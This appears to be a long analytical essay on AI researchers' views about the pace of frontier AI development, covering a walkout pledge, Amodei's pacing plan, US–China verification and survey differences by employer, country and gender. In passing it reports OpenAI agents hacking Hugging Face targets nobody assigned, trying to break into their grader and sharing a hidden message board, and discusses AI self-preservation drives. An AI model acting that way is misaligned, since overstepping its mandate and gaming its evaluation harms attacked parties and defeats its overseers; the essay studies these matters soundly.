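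A survey would first test whether any version of the pledge is acceptable to enough people. Signatories would then give their real names and prove where they worked, but the website would keep the names secret unless the condition was met. Meanwhile, it would publish running totals for each company without naming the company. These totals would be useful even if the pledge failed, because agreeing to risk one's job is stronger evidence of conviction than signing a request to the government.

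The condition is hard to meet because every frontier company must reach the threshold of *N* pledges. If *N* were 100 and every first-day signatory of *Pacing the Frontier* had pledged, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would have passed easily, but Meta, with 62 signatories, would have fallen short. The proposal also counts xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek as frontier companies. Employers outside the top four had 18 signatories in total, so these three could not all have reached even a threshold of ten. Dropping the Chinese companies would make the condition easier to meet, but some American researchers might then refuse to take part.

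The proposal acknowledges other obstacles. Employers could dismiss people who walked out, and foreign staff on H-1B visas would have 60 days to find a new sponsor. Chinese researchers might face consequences worse than losing a job. Verifying a work email address may always carry some risk that the employer will notice. Some people who fear extinction from AI keep working on AI because they think their own project is harmless or that the benefits outweigh the danger, and the pledge would not change their minds.

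The proposal is less convincing about what a failure would show. It suggests that too few signatures from researchers would strengthen the case for government action by proving that the industry won't restrain itself. They might, but low numbers could equally mean that most researchers don't want to stop or didn't trust the website.

One commenter suggested that progress may depend more on computing power and data than on researchers, in which case a walkout would slow it very little. The same commenter estimated that less trustworthy companies were only two to five months behind the leaders, and concluded that a year-long halt would fail unless xAI's staff joined in. The proposal's author answered that companies are still generally thought to need their researchers, but conceded that researchers may not have this much influence for much longer. They would lose it if research were automated,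 because a company whose models did the work could continue during a strike.

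## The arguments for slowing down, holding pace and speeding up

Researchers can sign the same statement, or give the same survey answer, for quite different reasons. Writing the reasons out as premises makes it easier to see where people disagree. Most of the disagreement about pace is over whether rival companies and China would slow down as well.

### The case for slowing down

Researchers who want slower progress usually rely on three premises:

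1. AI is becoming more capable faster than developers are learning to understand and control it.
2. Developers would use extra time to close that gap.
3. Companies and countries can coordinate a slowdown and check that the others are keeping to it.

The conclusion that frontier development should slow down depends on all three, and on the assumption that the delay would not do more harm than good.

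Dario Amodei, who was an AI researcher before he became Anthropic's chief executive, accepts the first two premises and thinks the third is at least partly achievable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for his alarm. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents hacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to break into the system grading their work. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, also accepts the first premise. In *Pacing consensus*, Sloan (2026) quotes his view that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

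Critics of the first premise can point to mixed evidence of faster progress. Researchers at the Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, examined the claims behind the July 2026 statement by company employees. They found good evidence that AI is taking over more of AI research. The length of the software tasks that models can complete doubles about every seven months. On one open problem in AI safety, Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, compared with 23% for two human researchers given a similar amount of time. It is less clear that this has sped up AI progress overall. Anthropic's own tests put its Mythos models on a steeper trend, but in August 2026 the independent research group Epoch AI saw no recent acceleration.

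But the premise doesn't require acceleration, because even steady progress widens the gap if developers can't control the models they have. Mowshowitz's *The Pacing of the Frontier* describes how OpenAI trained models for months while the models had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and noticed only after the attack on Hugging Face. Amodei says similar but milder incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which suggests the cause isn't just carelessness at one company.

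On the second premise, Amodei thinks a slowdown would have achieved little in 2023. Models then couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive anyone very well, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are far more instructive, and that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk.

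His analogy also suggests the objection that if studying the models of 2023 taught researchers so little about those of 2026, studying today's models may teach them little about those of 2029. The best reply is that Amodei isn't proposing to halt training, so researchers would still get new models to study, with more time for each. Current models also already cheat and attack in the ways that worry him.

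A more practical objection is that companies might not use the time gained by slowing down for safety. A developer that trains new models more slowly could move its staff to advertising products. IFP would make the use of the time part of the policy. The government would identify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed a threshold, incentives would encourage it to move computing power and staff to safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI. This would prevent idle delay, but wider use of existing AI would not help developers control the next model.

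### Whether rivals would slow down too

The third premise is the most contested. Anthropic has said that a pause by one lab alone "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that is missing. Downes (2026) quotes this remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on Amodei's essay of the same title, and doubts that Amodei's measures match the risk he describes.

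Coordinating a slowdown is easier among rival companies in the same country than between countries. Competition law may forbid companies from agreeing to hold back their products, and Amodei concedes that some useful forms of coordination are legally difficult. But a government can permit such an agreement or set one limit for all of them, while no government can do that for both the United States and China.

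Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead China, according to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*. A little algebra shows how tight this limit is. Suppose American developers are *L* months ahead and both sides advance at speed 1. The Americans then slow to speed *r* while the Chinese carry on. The Chinese catch up after *t* months, when

L + r × t = t, so t = L ÷ (1 − r).

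Suppose the Americans lead by *L* months and slow to a fraction *r* of their original speed, while China keeps its pace and draws level after *t* months. By then the Americans are (1 − *r*) × *t* months behind their original schedule, which equals *L*. With a lead of six months, halving their speed gives them a year before China draws level, but delays their own progress by only six months. A gentler slowdown would last longer, but the total delay would still be six months.

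Amodei estimated in July that training on the outputs of American models can keep Chinese developers within a few months of the frontier. If he is right, a slowdown by democracies alone can't provide the year or two he wants.

American developers could delay for longer without losing their lead if China slowed down somewhat as well. If L is the American lead, and r and *c* are the American and Chinese speeds as fractions of full speed, the possible delay is L × (1 − r) ÷ (*c* − r). With a six-month lead and the Americans at half speed, a Chinese slowdown of only a quarter doubles the delay to a year. That slowdown could come from an agreement or from a shortage of chips. This helps to explain why Amodei wants both talks with China and strict export controls, and why Anthropic puts so much weight on democracies' lead in computing power.

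The calculation is probably too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats China's pace as independent of America's. Chinese developers who learn from American models would have less to learn from if those models improved more slowly.

Some critics reject the idea of a race altogether. Bauschard, who teaches debating, asks what a country would be leading in, since one country might have the best model while the other has more factories, robots and engineers. He argues that a lead matters only if it lets one side do something the other can't counter. He also fears that a large American lead could provoke China to act, for example against Taiwan, before the lead became permanent. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* similarly objects to treating the competition as one that only one side can win.

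Bauschard sees a contradiction in fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. The objection is less of a problem than he suggests, because Amodei's argument covers both cases. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent, and thinks that if those projects avoided disaster, China could dominate democracies militarily. Bauschard's question about what counts as a lead is harder to answer, and Amodei's limit on slowing down means little without an answer.

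It is also uncertain whether China would agree to anything. Parekh (2026), in *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, summed up both governments' first reaction to Amodei's essay as "Washington and Beijing pass". Later in September, the White House announced steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. In *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), the Center for American Progress had urged the two governments to go further and discuss pacing in their AI talks that month. The Toda Peace Institute argues that countries are unlikely to cooperate with rules they had no part in writing. That counts against settling everything among democracies first and then presenting the result to China.

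### What verification would require

If neither government trusts the other, each needs a way to check what the other is doing. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* argues that verification technology would let both countries pace automated AI development without naive trust, as it did with nuclear weapons. The comparison is encouraging but limited, because AI progress comes partly from ideas, which inspectors can't count the way they count missiles.

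The parties would first need a limit they could measure. The obvious candidate is computing power, because advanced chips are expensive, bulky and hard to make. However, better algorithms get more out of the same chips, so a fixed cap on computing would hold capability back less each year. A limit on how much AI research AI systems do would address the worry more directly, but that activity would be much harder to observe.

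Inspectors would then have to know where the chips are and what they are being used for. A data centre training a new model can look much like one running an existing model for customers. MIRI's research might allow inspectors to rerun a company's declared calculations, but this would not help with undeclared data centres. Governments would have to find those through chip sales, power use and intelligence. Neither side would allow inspections that did not protect its trade and military secrets.

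Finally, the system would have to detect cheating before the cheater gained a decisive advantage. If a secret project could do that in six months and inspectors needed nine to discover it, an honest government would be foolish to rely on the inspectors.

Little of the technology needed to verify a slowdown exists yet. IFP wants the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, to lead a consortium with industry that would build prototypes, hardware testbeds and one fully verifiable data centre. It also wants intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring another country's computing power without that country's help. *The architecture of a pause* (Sloan, 2026) reports that Anthropic promised in June to help build systems that would let developers confirm that others around the world had stopped or slowed. *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (CNA, 2026) cites an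 expert who thinks a slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War's nuclear treaties.

The lack of tools is a good reason to doubt that a global slowdown could start soon, but not a reason to delay developing them. The employees who signed the July statement asked for little more than the development of these tools.

### The case for keeping or raising the pace

People who oppose a slowdown also tend to give three reasons, but unlike the premises for slowing down, any one of these could be enough if it were strong:

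1. Delay costs lives and knowledge, because AI will speed up medicine and science.
2. If some developers slow down, they hand the lead to others.
3. The risks are overstated, or people can best deal with them by building systems and learning from what goes wrong.

Amodei has a personal connection to the argument that slowing AI would delay its benefits. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. IFP's researchers also warn against slowing frontier AI development lightly, because it could improve health and economic growth.

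Slowing AI development could delay new treatments. One objection is that drug discovery isn't the slow part, since clinical trials take years and a better model doesn't make patients respond sooner. That is true, but if a model finds a drug a year later, the trials and the treatment start a year later too, unless promising drugs are already waiting for trials. A better objection is that a slowdown at the frontier needn't slow the use of existing models, and that computing power taken from automated AI research could go to medicine.

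The other reply is that a catastrophe would do far more harm than a delay. Suppose a slowdown postponed all of AI's benefits by one year, and that those benefits would otherwise arrive evenly over 50 years. The delay would lose a fiftieth of the total, so it would be justified if it cut the chance of losing everything by more than 2 percentage points. Someone who puts the whole risk at 1% should therefore refuse, while someone who puts it at 10% and thinks a year of safety research would remove a quarter of it should accept. This calculation ignores how the losses and gains are distributed. People who are ill now would bear much of the loss, and most of the gain would go to people who are healthy or not yet born.

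Anthropic says it won't pause alone because it fears handing the lead to a rival. The strength of that argument depends on how long the lead is and whether anyone can verify what a rival is doing. It is a much stronger argument against slowing alone than against a verified agreement.

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, thinks the risks of superintelligence are overstated. In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), he argues that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine and that scaling up language models won't be nearly enough. He regards the claim that models will close the gap by improving themselves as a futurist trope from the 1960s.

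In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates three claims that Newport rejects together: imminent self-improvement, imminent superintelligence and a rapid transformation of the world. He notes that each is about both a direction and a speed. Newport's doubts are strongest about the speed, and his doubts don't affect a good part of the case for slowing down, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face weren't superintelligent. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, and his argument doesn't require that swarm to be superintelligent either. Newport isn't arguing for more speed, as his title makes clear.

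The history of engineering supports the argument for building and learning from mistakes, and even the Hugging Face attack can count in its favour, because the attack did little damage and taught the industry a lot. This approach works as long as mistakes stay small. Those who want a slowdown think mistakes will soon be too large to recover from, while those who don't want one expect more warnings first. The evidence so far fits both predictions.

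### Amodei's three steps

Amodei uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm that they have. In a November follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

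| Step | What would happen | What it depends on | Position in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the access of an employee | Outsiders can tell whether a company is keeping its commitments | Anthropic has begun; OpenAI has promised to do the same |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on unchecked progress, with government support | Rival companies would comply, and the lead over China is long enough | A proposal, with an outline for a US law |
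| Global coordination | The US and its allies seek agreement with China and keep their export controls | China would agree, and each side could check the other | Steps towards an incident hotline |

Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, points out that only the first step is a commitment and the rest is a request to other people. That step gives outside evaluators permanent access to Anthropic, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*. The evaluators, from organisations such as METR, would check safety practices, report incidents and examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished product. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic already publishes hundreds of pages on each model's risks, but he admits that "we are still the ones choosing what to include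 and omit". The blogger Brittney Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, uses this line to support her own argument that a long report isn't necessarily a complete one.

Embedding evaluators, the part of the plan already under way, doesn't slow development, so a company can do it without waiting for rivals. It matters because the other two steps can't work without some way to check on companies. Those two steps would change the pace, and they depend on rivals slowing down too.

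In his November essay, he describes the law he wants in more detail. It would require risk assessments, testing and audits, and embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that improves itself without people involved, and control the pace of frontier AI development itself.

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, objects more to Amodei proposing the plan than to the plan itself. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that a commercial race is a recipe for terrible outcomes, but he doubts that the industry should police itself, especially under a plan from the company that is winning. A common speed limit would tend to keep the companies in their current order. Amodei can fairly answer that he has asked the government to bind Anthropic too. OpenAI similarly wrote in June that no single lab or company should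 decide the pace. Karpf's objection is therefore strongest if no law follows and the companies are left to make their own arrangement.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects from the other side that Anthropic's standards are "woefully inadequate". Amodei hopes that a careful leading company will get its rivals to adopt better safety practices, but concedes that being in the lead also accelerates the field. With standards this low, Mowshowitz thinks the benefit does not justify the acceleration. He still supports much of the proposed law, and agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead of China to take reasonable precautions.

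### How companies and the US government answered

The heads of the other leading companies divided within days. Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*, collected their responses.

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. He said progress would remain rapid but should be slower than it could be, because safety work is worth the significant sacrifices it requires. Gonzalez (2026), in *Tech leaders take opposing positions on AI slowdown*, adds that Altman had called for a compact between Washington and Beijing and said OpenAI was collaborating with Anthropic and Google. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI, wrote "Dario is right". He has suggested that competitors review each other's models for a week or two before release, since they have the expertise and a motive to find faults. Demis Hassabis, the chairman of Google DeepMind, thought the direction was correct but the details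 were unfinished. He had already proposed a standards body that industry would probably have to fund, modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers.

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed "deliberate pacing" and embedded evaluators but didn't want a handful of companies to control the process. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, shared the aim of safe development but accused Anthropic of adding to the risks by treating its model Claude too much like a person.

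Mark Zuckerberg of Meta rejected a coordinated slowdown. He argued that every lab has the responsibility and the incentive to move only as fast as it safely can, and that companies already face "significant liability" for harm. His chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, had signed the July statement, which says that no company wants to slow down alone. The two men's positions are compatible if Zhao wanted only the option of a slowdown, but Zuckerberg's account of the incentives differs from the statement's. Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, went further and said that market forces made new laws unnecessary.

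Market forces and liability restrain companies that sell faulty products, but they work less well on models that no customer has used, such as the unreleased OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face. Liability also comes after the damage, and a company can't pay for a disaster that costs more than it owns. Amodei and Mowshowitz both want to keep liability and add regulation, which seems right if the possible harms are as large as they think.

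Commercial interest doesn't fully explain positions on the pace of development. A slowdown might reduce Nvidia's chip sales, and Anthropic has a lead to protect. But Altman and Musk endorsed a plan from a competitor that was ahead of them.

President Trump rejected the plan, saying it would hand China an advantage, according to a personal newsletter (Grech, 2026). *Dario Is Right*, the newsletter piece, also reports that on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy" and said the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. A week later, he said at the United Nations that whoever wins "super intelligence", his new name for AI, "wins" (Sinha, 2026, *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*).

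His administration's actions have been less consistent with that view than his speeches. In June, according to Parekh, it had taken Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, followed the speech at the United Nations. Amodei says it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. The government seems willing to restrain particular companies and have outsiders check them, but not to slow American AI as a whole.

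### Institutions and adoption

A third group of researchers thinks that both sides pay too much attention to the speed of capability. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announce a research organisation built on this view. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People and organisations change slowly, and this limits AI's effects on society more than capabilities do.
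2. Highly capable models will continue to be widely available.
3. So society should rely on many defences at once, above all on better institutions and on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from harm.

They call AI transformative, expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, and take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research. Narayanan and Kapoor set out an earlier version of the argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay counts electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies. A critical response, *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suggests that the essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may well explain its popularity, but it has no bearing on whether the essay is right.

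Their first premise is convincing for benefits but less so for harms. A hospital can't use a new diagnostic model until it has trained staff, settled who is liable and connected the model to its records. But nobody had to adopt OpenAI's agents for them to attack Hugging Face, and a criminal doesn't need approval to use a hacking tool. Kapoor and colleagues can reply that this is why they want resilience, since a well-defended network withstands an attack whether a person or a swarm of agents launches it. That reply works for software, but defences against an engineered virus may take much longer to build than the virus itself.

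The second premise divides them most clearly from Amodei. If capable models will spread anyway, slowing the leading companies gives society a little time but no lasting protection. Kapoor and colleagues accept that slowing the pace of change can give society valuable time, but they criticise relying on slower capabilities as the main defence, as some of the industry's strongest critics do. They observe that these critics, like many AI chief executives, expect superintelligence to overcome whatever might limit its effects on society.

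They also have evidence on self-improvement. In their tests, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the research papers that frontier agents produced, and they see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. If AI research is mostly open-ended, explosive progress is further off than Amodei fears. But much of AI research consists of improving a measurable score, which agents do well.

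People with this view might choose any of the middle answers on a survey scale from "much slower" to "much faster", because the question doesn't measure what they care about.

### Slowing alone and slowing together

A researcher can want the whole world to slow down and still oppose slowing down alone. Suppose she scores the possible outcomes from 0 to 10:

| | Rivals slow down | Rivals carry on |
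|---|---|---|
| Her company slows down | 10 | 0 |
| Her company carries on | 6 | 4 |

A researcher at an AI company might like a general slowdown best and fear most that her company slows down and a less careful one takes the lead. Say the first outcome is worth 10 to her and the second 0, while carrying on is worth 6 if rivals slow down and 4 if they don't. If *p* is the chance that rivals will slow down, slowing down is worth 10p to her and carrying on is worth 6p + 4(1 − p), so slowing down is better only when *p* is above one half. With the same values, she wants her company to carry on when *p* is 30% and to slow down when it is 70%. Verification would matter to her because it raises *p*.

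This argument wouldn't persuade everyone. Someone who thinks the winner of the race gains everything might score racing ahead while rivals slow down at 12 instead of 6. With that score, carrying on is better whatever the rivals do, even with perfect inspections, so an agreement would hold only if breaking it brought a penalty. Trump's remarks at the United Nations suggest something like this view. Altman's call for a compact with Beijing is closer to the researcher's view.

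A researcher at an AI company who supports slowing down only if rivals do too would have chosen "slower" in the 2023 AI Impacts survey, whose question assumed that everyone changed speed together. She would say no if a survey asked whether her own company should slow down whatever its rivals did. If it asked whether "AI companies should slow down", her answer would depend on whether she pictured them doing it together.

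A politician therefore can't take the 35% who preferred slower progress in 2023 as support for a slowdown by one country. Nor would a majority against a national slowdown show that researchers like the current pace. A survey would have to ask the same people about a slowdown by one country and a slowdown that other countries joined, then ask those whose answers differed how sure they would need to be that the other countries had slowed down.

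## How views differ by employer, country, gender and outlook

When AI Impacts asked about the pace of AI development in 2023, almost three quarters of respondents wanted it to be faster or slower, but the average answer was close to "current speed".

In a study published in 2025, Bao, Calice and Brossard found a similar pattern when they grouped 2,352 AI scientists by how much risk and benefit they saw in AI. O'Donovan and colleagues report that 41% of the scientists were ambivalent, meaning that they saw both high risks and high benefits. Another 29% were in a group the team called "ambiguous", 21% were positive, just under 10% were sceptical and only 0.2% were indifferent. An ambivalent scientist and an indifferent one would both land in the middle of a single scale from harmful to beneficial. A third of the UCL respondents in 2024 thought that AI's risks and benefits were roughly equal,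 according to Tech Brew, and Bao's figures suggest that few of them were indifferent.

### Selection, interest and knowledge

If engineers at AI companies trust those companies more than professors do, there could be several reasons. People who distrusted the companies may never have applied for jobs there. The engineers' salaries and shares also depend on the companies' success, which may influence their views. Or the engineers may be better informed, because they have seen how carefully their colleagues work, while professors can only read about it.

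To distinguish these explanations, a survey would have to question the same people repeatedly, starting before their first job. If selection is responsible, future engineers will already be more trusting as students. If self-interest is responsible, their trust should fade after they leave their jobs and sell their shares, whereas trust based on what they learned there should last. No published survey appears to have followed AI researchers this way. The surveys that compare groups of researchers questioned each person only once, so they provide only indirect evidence about causes.

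### Employer

The largest measured difference between company and university researchers is in their confidence in companies. *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that in 2024, 60% of the experts Pew surveyed at colleges and universities had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies and 55% of all the experts. These figures imply that company staff made up about a quarter of the sample, or roughly 240 people, if experts who worked elsewhere answered as the academics did.

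The two groups had similar views of the government's ability to regulate AI, so company staff don't seem to be more trusting in general. This doesn't rule out any of the three explanations, because each predicts a difference in views of companies in particular. But self-interest can't fully explain the views of company staff, since almost four in ten of them lacked confidence in companies. Some of them may have been thinking of competitors, because the question covered US companies as a whole. Asking people about their own employer and its rivals separately would help to test this.

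The UCL survey, in which 77% of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, found mostly small differences between sectors. Researchers in firms agreed more often that the public worries too much about AI's risks. Similar shares in each sector thought that most people don't understand those risks and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. Asked for the one thing that worried them most, 7% of researchers in firms and 4% in universities mentioned hype, while 9% and 7% mentioned jobs. About 2% of university researchers mentioned the environment, compared with almost nobody in firms. Karanam's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* reports that the 3% who were most worried about existential risk were about as common in industry as in academia.

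Some of these small gaps may be due to chance. The team sorted the answers into 51 categories and compared them across five characteristics, including sector and gender. Testing every combination would have meant 255 comparisons, and about 13 would have been statistically significant at the usual threshold even if no real differences existed. The two-point gap on jobs could easily be due to chance, while the gap on hype is better supported.

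Self-interest doesn't easily explain company researchers' views on hype, because companies gain from enthusiasm about AI and their staff might be expected to complain about it less. People who build products may know better than most how often those products fail. That would also fit their view that the public worries too much, since someone who thinks AI is less powerful than advertised may find both the excitement and the fear excessive. Or they may resent other companies' hype.

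On other subjects, employer makes little difference. Industry and university researchers opposed autonomous weapons almost equally in 2019, and the UCL team found no significant difference between them on permission for training data. But in the interviews about automated AI research, academics and staff of frontier companies differed much more over explosive progress. A survey category such as "industry" combines frontier companies with firms that use AI to inspect crops or read invoices, so it could hide a large difference between frontier staff and other researchers.

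### Country

In the 2019 GovAI survey, respondents with a first degree from China stood out for their trust in Chinese technology companies and their mild support for surveillance work. They made up only about 15% of those who answered about surveillance. If their share was the same among those who rated companies, each Chinese company received fewer than 21 ratings from them, too few to raise its average much. For example, if they gave Baidu an average of 1.5 out of 3, the same as OpenAI's average among all respondents, the others would have given Baidu about 0.3, compared with its overall average of 0.50.

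Familiarity may explain the gap, because someone who grew up using Baidu and has friends working there probably knows more about it than someone who has only read headlines about censorship. Self-interest may also play a part, since these companies are likely employers for researchers who return to China. Selection may matter too, because the survey reached only people who had published at two leading international conferences. Comparing researchers who studied in China and stayed with those who now work abroad could test the self-interest explanation, but the groups in the GovAI survey are too small to divide further.

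O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL may already have better data. About 300 of their respondents worked in China, enough to estimate their opinions to within about 6 percentage points, ignoring any bias in who took part. The team has not broken its results down by country, except to check that researchers in the UK did not differ substantially from the rest. The English-only questionnaire would have missed some Chinese researchers, and people in any country may hesitate to criticise their government to a stranger.

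The closest thing to a survey of Chinese AI researchers is an April 2024 survey of 1,028 students at Peking University and Tsinghua University, China's two most prestigious universities, by a team with ties to Peking University. Asked a question modelled on the 2023 pause letter, 43% opposed a worldwide pause of at least six months on developing large AI systems, 35% supported it and 21% were neutral or uncertain, according to the Jamestown Foundation. The students were more divided than the stereotype of Chinese enthusiasm for AI suggests. However, it is unclear how many of them will do AI research, and nobody has put the same question to a comparable group of Western researchers.

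### Gender

Women who work on AI are much less optimistic about it than men who do. The table shows results from Pew's 2024 surveys, including the public's answers to the same questions.

| View | Expert men | Expert women | US men | US women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the US over 20 years | 63% | 36% | 22% | 12% |
| More excited than concerned about AI in daily life | 53% | 30% | 15% | 7% |
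| AI is more likely to benefit than harm them personally | 81% | 64% | 31% | 18% |

The published totals imply that women made up a little over a quarter of the experts, or around 280 people. With groups of that size, the 27-point gap between men and women on AI's effect on the country has a margin of error of about 7 points. The headline figure of 56% for all experts also depends on the share of women among them. If half of the experts had been women, and men and women had each answered as they did, the figure would have been about 50%.

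Pew Research Center describes the gender gap in views of AI as wider among experts than among the public. This is true in percentage points, but so few members of the public are positive about AI that there is less room for a gap. Comparing odds (the share who hold a view divided by the share who don't) is fairer. Men's odds of being more excited than concerned about AI are 2.6 times women's among experts and 2.3 times women's among the public, so working on AI seems to leave the gender difference roughly unchanged.

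This counts against a simple selection explanation. If the field attracted only women who were as enthusiastic as its men, the gap would shrink among experts. Differences in specialism are harder to rule out as an explanation. Pew's list of conferences included two on ethics, and if women are more common there, some of the gender gap may reflect a difference between ethics researchers and engineers. Pew could check this by comparing men and women from the same conference, but it hasn't published such a comparison.

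Female experts were far more worried than male experts about bias, data misuse and inaccurate information, but about equally worried about impersonation and job loss. This suggests that the difference comes from a particular kind of knowledge rather than general pessimism, which would have shown up on every item. Only 27% of the women thought that the people who design AI take women's perspectives into account at least somewhat well, compared with 50% of the men. In the UCL survey, in which 18% of respondents were women, 8% of the women gave bias as their main worry, twice the share among men. O'Donovan and colleagues had expected something like this because of the argument in feminist sociology that people in marginal positions notice problems that others overlook. For example, a woman who has seen a hiring program mark down applicants like her has learned something about AI that benchmarks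 don't show. But the surveys didn't include questions about such experiences, so they can't test this explanation.

### Field's two groups

Beliefs about what AI is may divide researchers even more than their jobs do. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning, about 10% of the 1,090 he emailed. Most of those invited had written papers for NeurIPS. The respondents included 73 academics, 18 people working in industry and 10 safety researchers. Most of the safety researchers had taken part in the same Cambridge safety fellowship as Field.

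Respondents rated nine statements, and Field looked for answers that tended to go together. People who thought that future AI systems would be "tools without their own goals or drives" were more likely to think that catastrophic risks are overstated and that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. The opposite, "uncontrollable agent" view is that advanced systems will develop drives to preserve themselves and that researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

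Field did not assign each respondent to a group, so nobody knows how large the groups are. The closest evidence is that 37% agreed with the statement about tools and 51% expected drives for self-preservation to emerge. Many people must hold a mixture of the two views. For instance, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least 20% agreed with both. Those answers are compatible, since a risk can be exaggerated and still deserve attention. Field also counted two beliefs as linked if their correlation was at least 0.25, but at that level one answer accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. The tendencies are real, but calling them "two distinct world views" is too strong.

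Respondents were also split on when to build AGI, which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. Of those who answered, 23% wanted it as fast as possible, 28% soon, 42% eventually but not soon, and 7% never. People who wanted it sooner tended to hold the tool view. The share who wanted it as fast as possible was 36% in industry and 23% among academics, but the industry percentages are consistent with a group of just 14 people, five of whom gave that answer, which is far too few to show that employer matters.

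### Does learning about safety make people worry?

Field found that the least worried respondents also tended to know the fewest concepts from AI safety research. One such concept was instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with different goals would pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on or acquiring resources. Only 21% of all respondents knew it well or fairly well, about 16% knew a little about it, and the remaining 63% had at most heard the name. The abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.

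Scalable oversight refers to methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Among people who knew a good deal about it, 15% thought one could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the others. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, explaining the concepts better would reduce that scepticism.

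The correlation doesn't show that knowing the vocabulary makes people worry about AI, because the causation could run the other way. People who already worry about AI have a reason to read about its dangers, and they pick up the vocabulary as they read.

The way Field found his respondents could also produce much of the correlation. The safety researchers knew the concepts and mostly rejected the idea that one can always turn an AI off, giving it 1.3 on a scale from 1 to 5 while everybody else averaged about 2.9. Suppose they also averaged 3.5 out of 4 for knowledge of instrumental convergence, everyone else averaged 1.1, and the standard deviation across the whole sample was 1.4. These knowledge figures are invented, but they are close to what Field's results imply. If safety researchers were 9% of the sample, and knowledge made no difference at all within either group, the correlation would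 still be

0.09 × 0.91 × (3.5 − 1.1) × (1.3 − 2.9) ÷ (1.4 × 1.3) = −0.17,

where 1.3 in the last bracket is the standard deviation of the answers about turning AI off. The correlation Field measured was −0.30, so more than half of it could come from including ten or so people from a safety fellowship. He could check by leaving them out.

The finding also depends on which question is used to measure worry. Knowledge of instrumental convergence correlated only weakly (0.09) with the view that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and knowledge of the other concepts correlated no more strongly. The people who knew most about Markov random fields, a fairly specialised machine learning tool, were more likely to think AGI too distant to worry about. A sceptic could with as much justification use that result to argue that worry comes from ignorance of machine learning.

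All three explanations could apply here. Worried people may choose safety work, and their careers then depend on others taking the danger seriously. Engineers may have the opposite incentive. Safety researchers may also have learned something true that most researchers haven't had time to study.

Field included a small experiment, which could isolate the effect of learning. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three were warnings about advanced technology, by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner, and the fourth was a news article that didn't mention AGI. Respondents became slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the four texts had similar effects. Only 87 people reached the final part, about 22 for each text, so the experiment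 could have detected only a large effect. People also learn little about a subject from five minutes of reading. A better test would use a lottery to choose which applicants could take a course on AI safety, then compare the two groups' views a year later. No such trial of AI researchers appears to exist.

### Believing that AGI is inevitable

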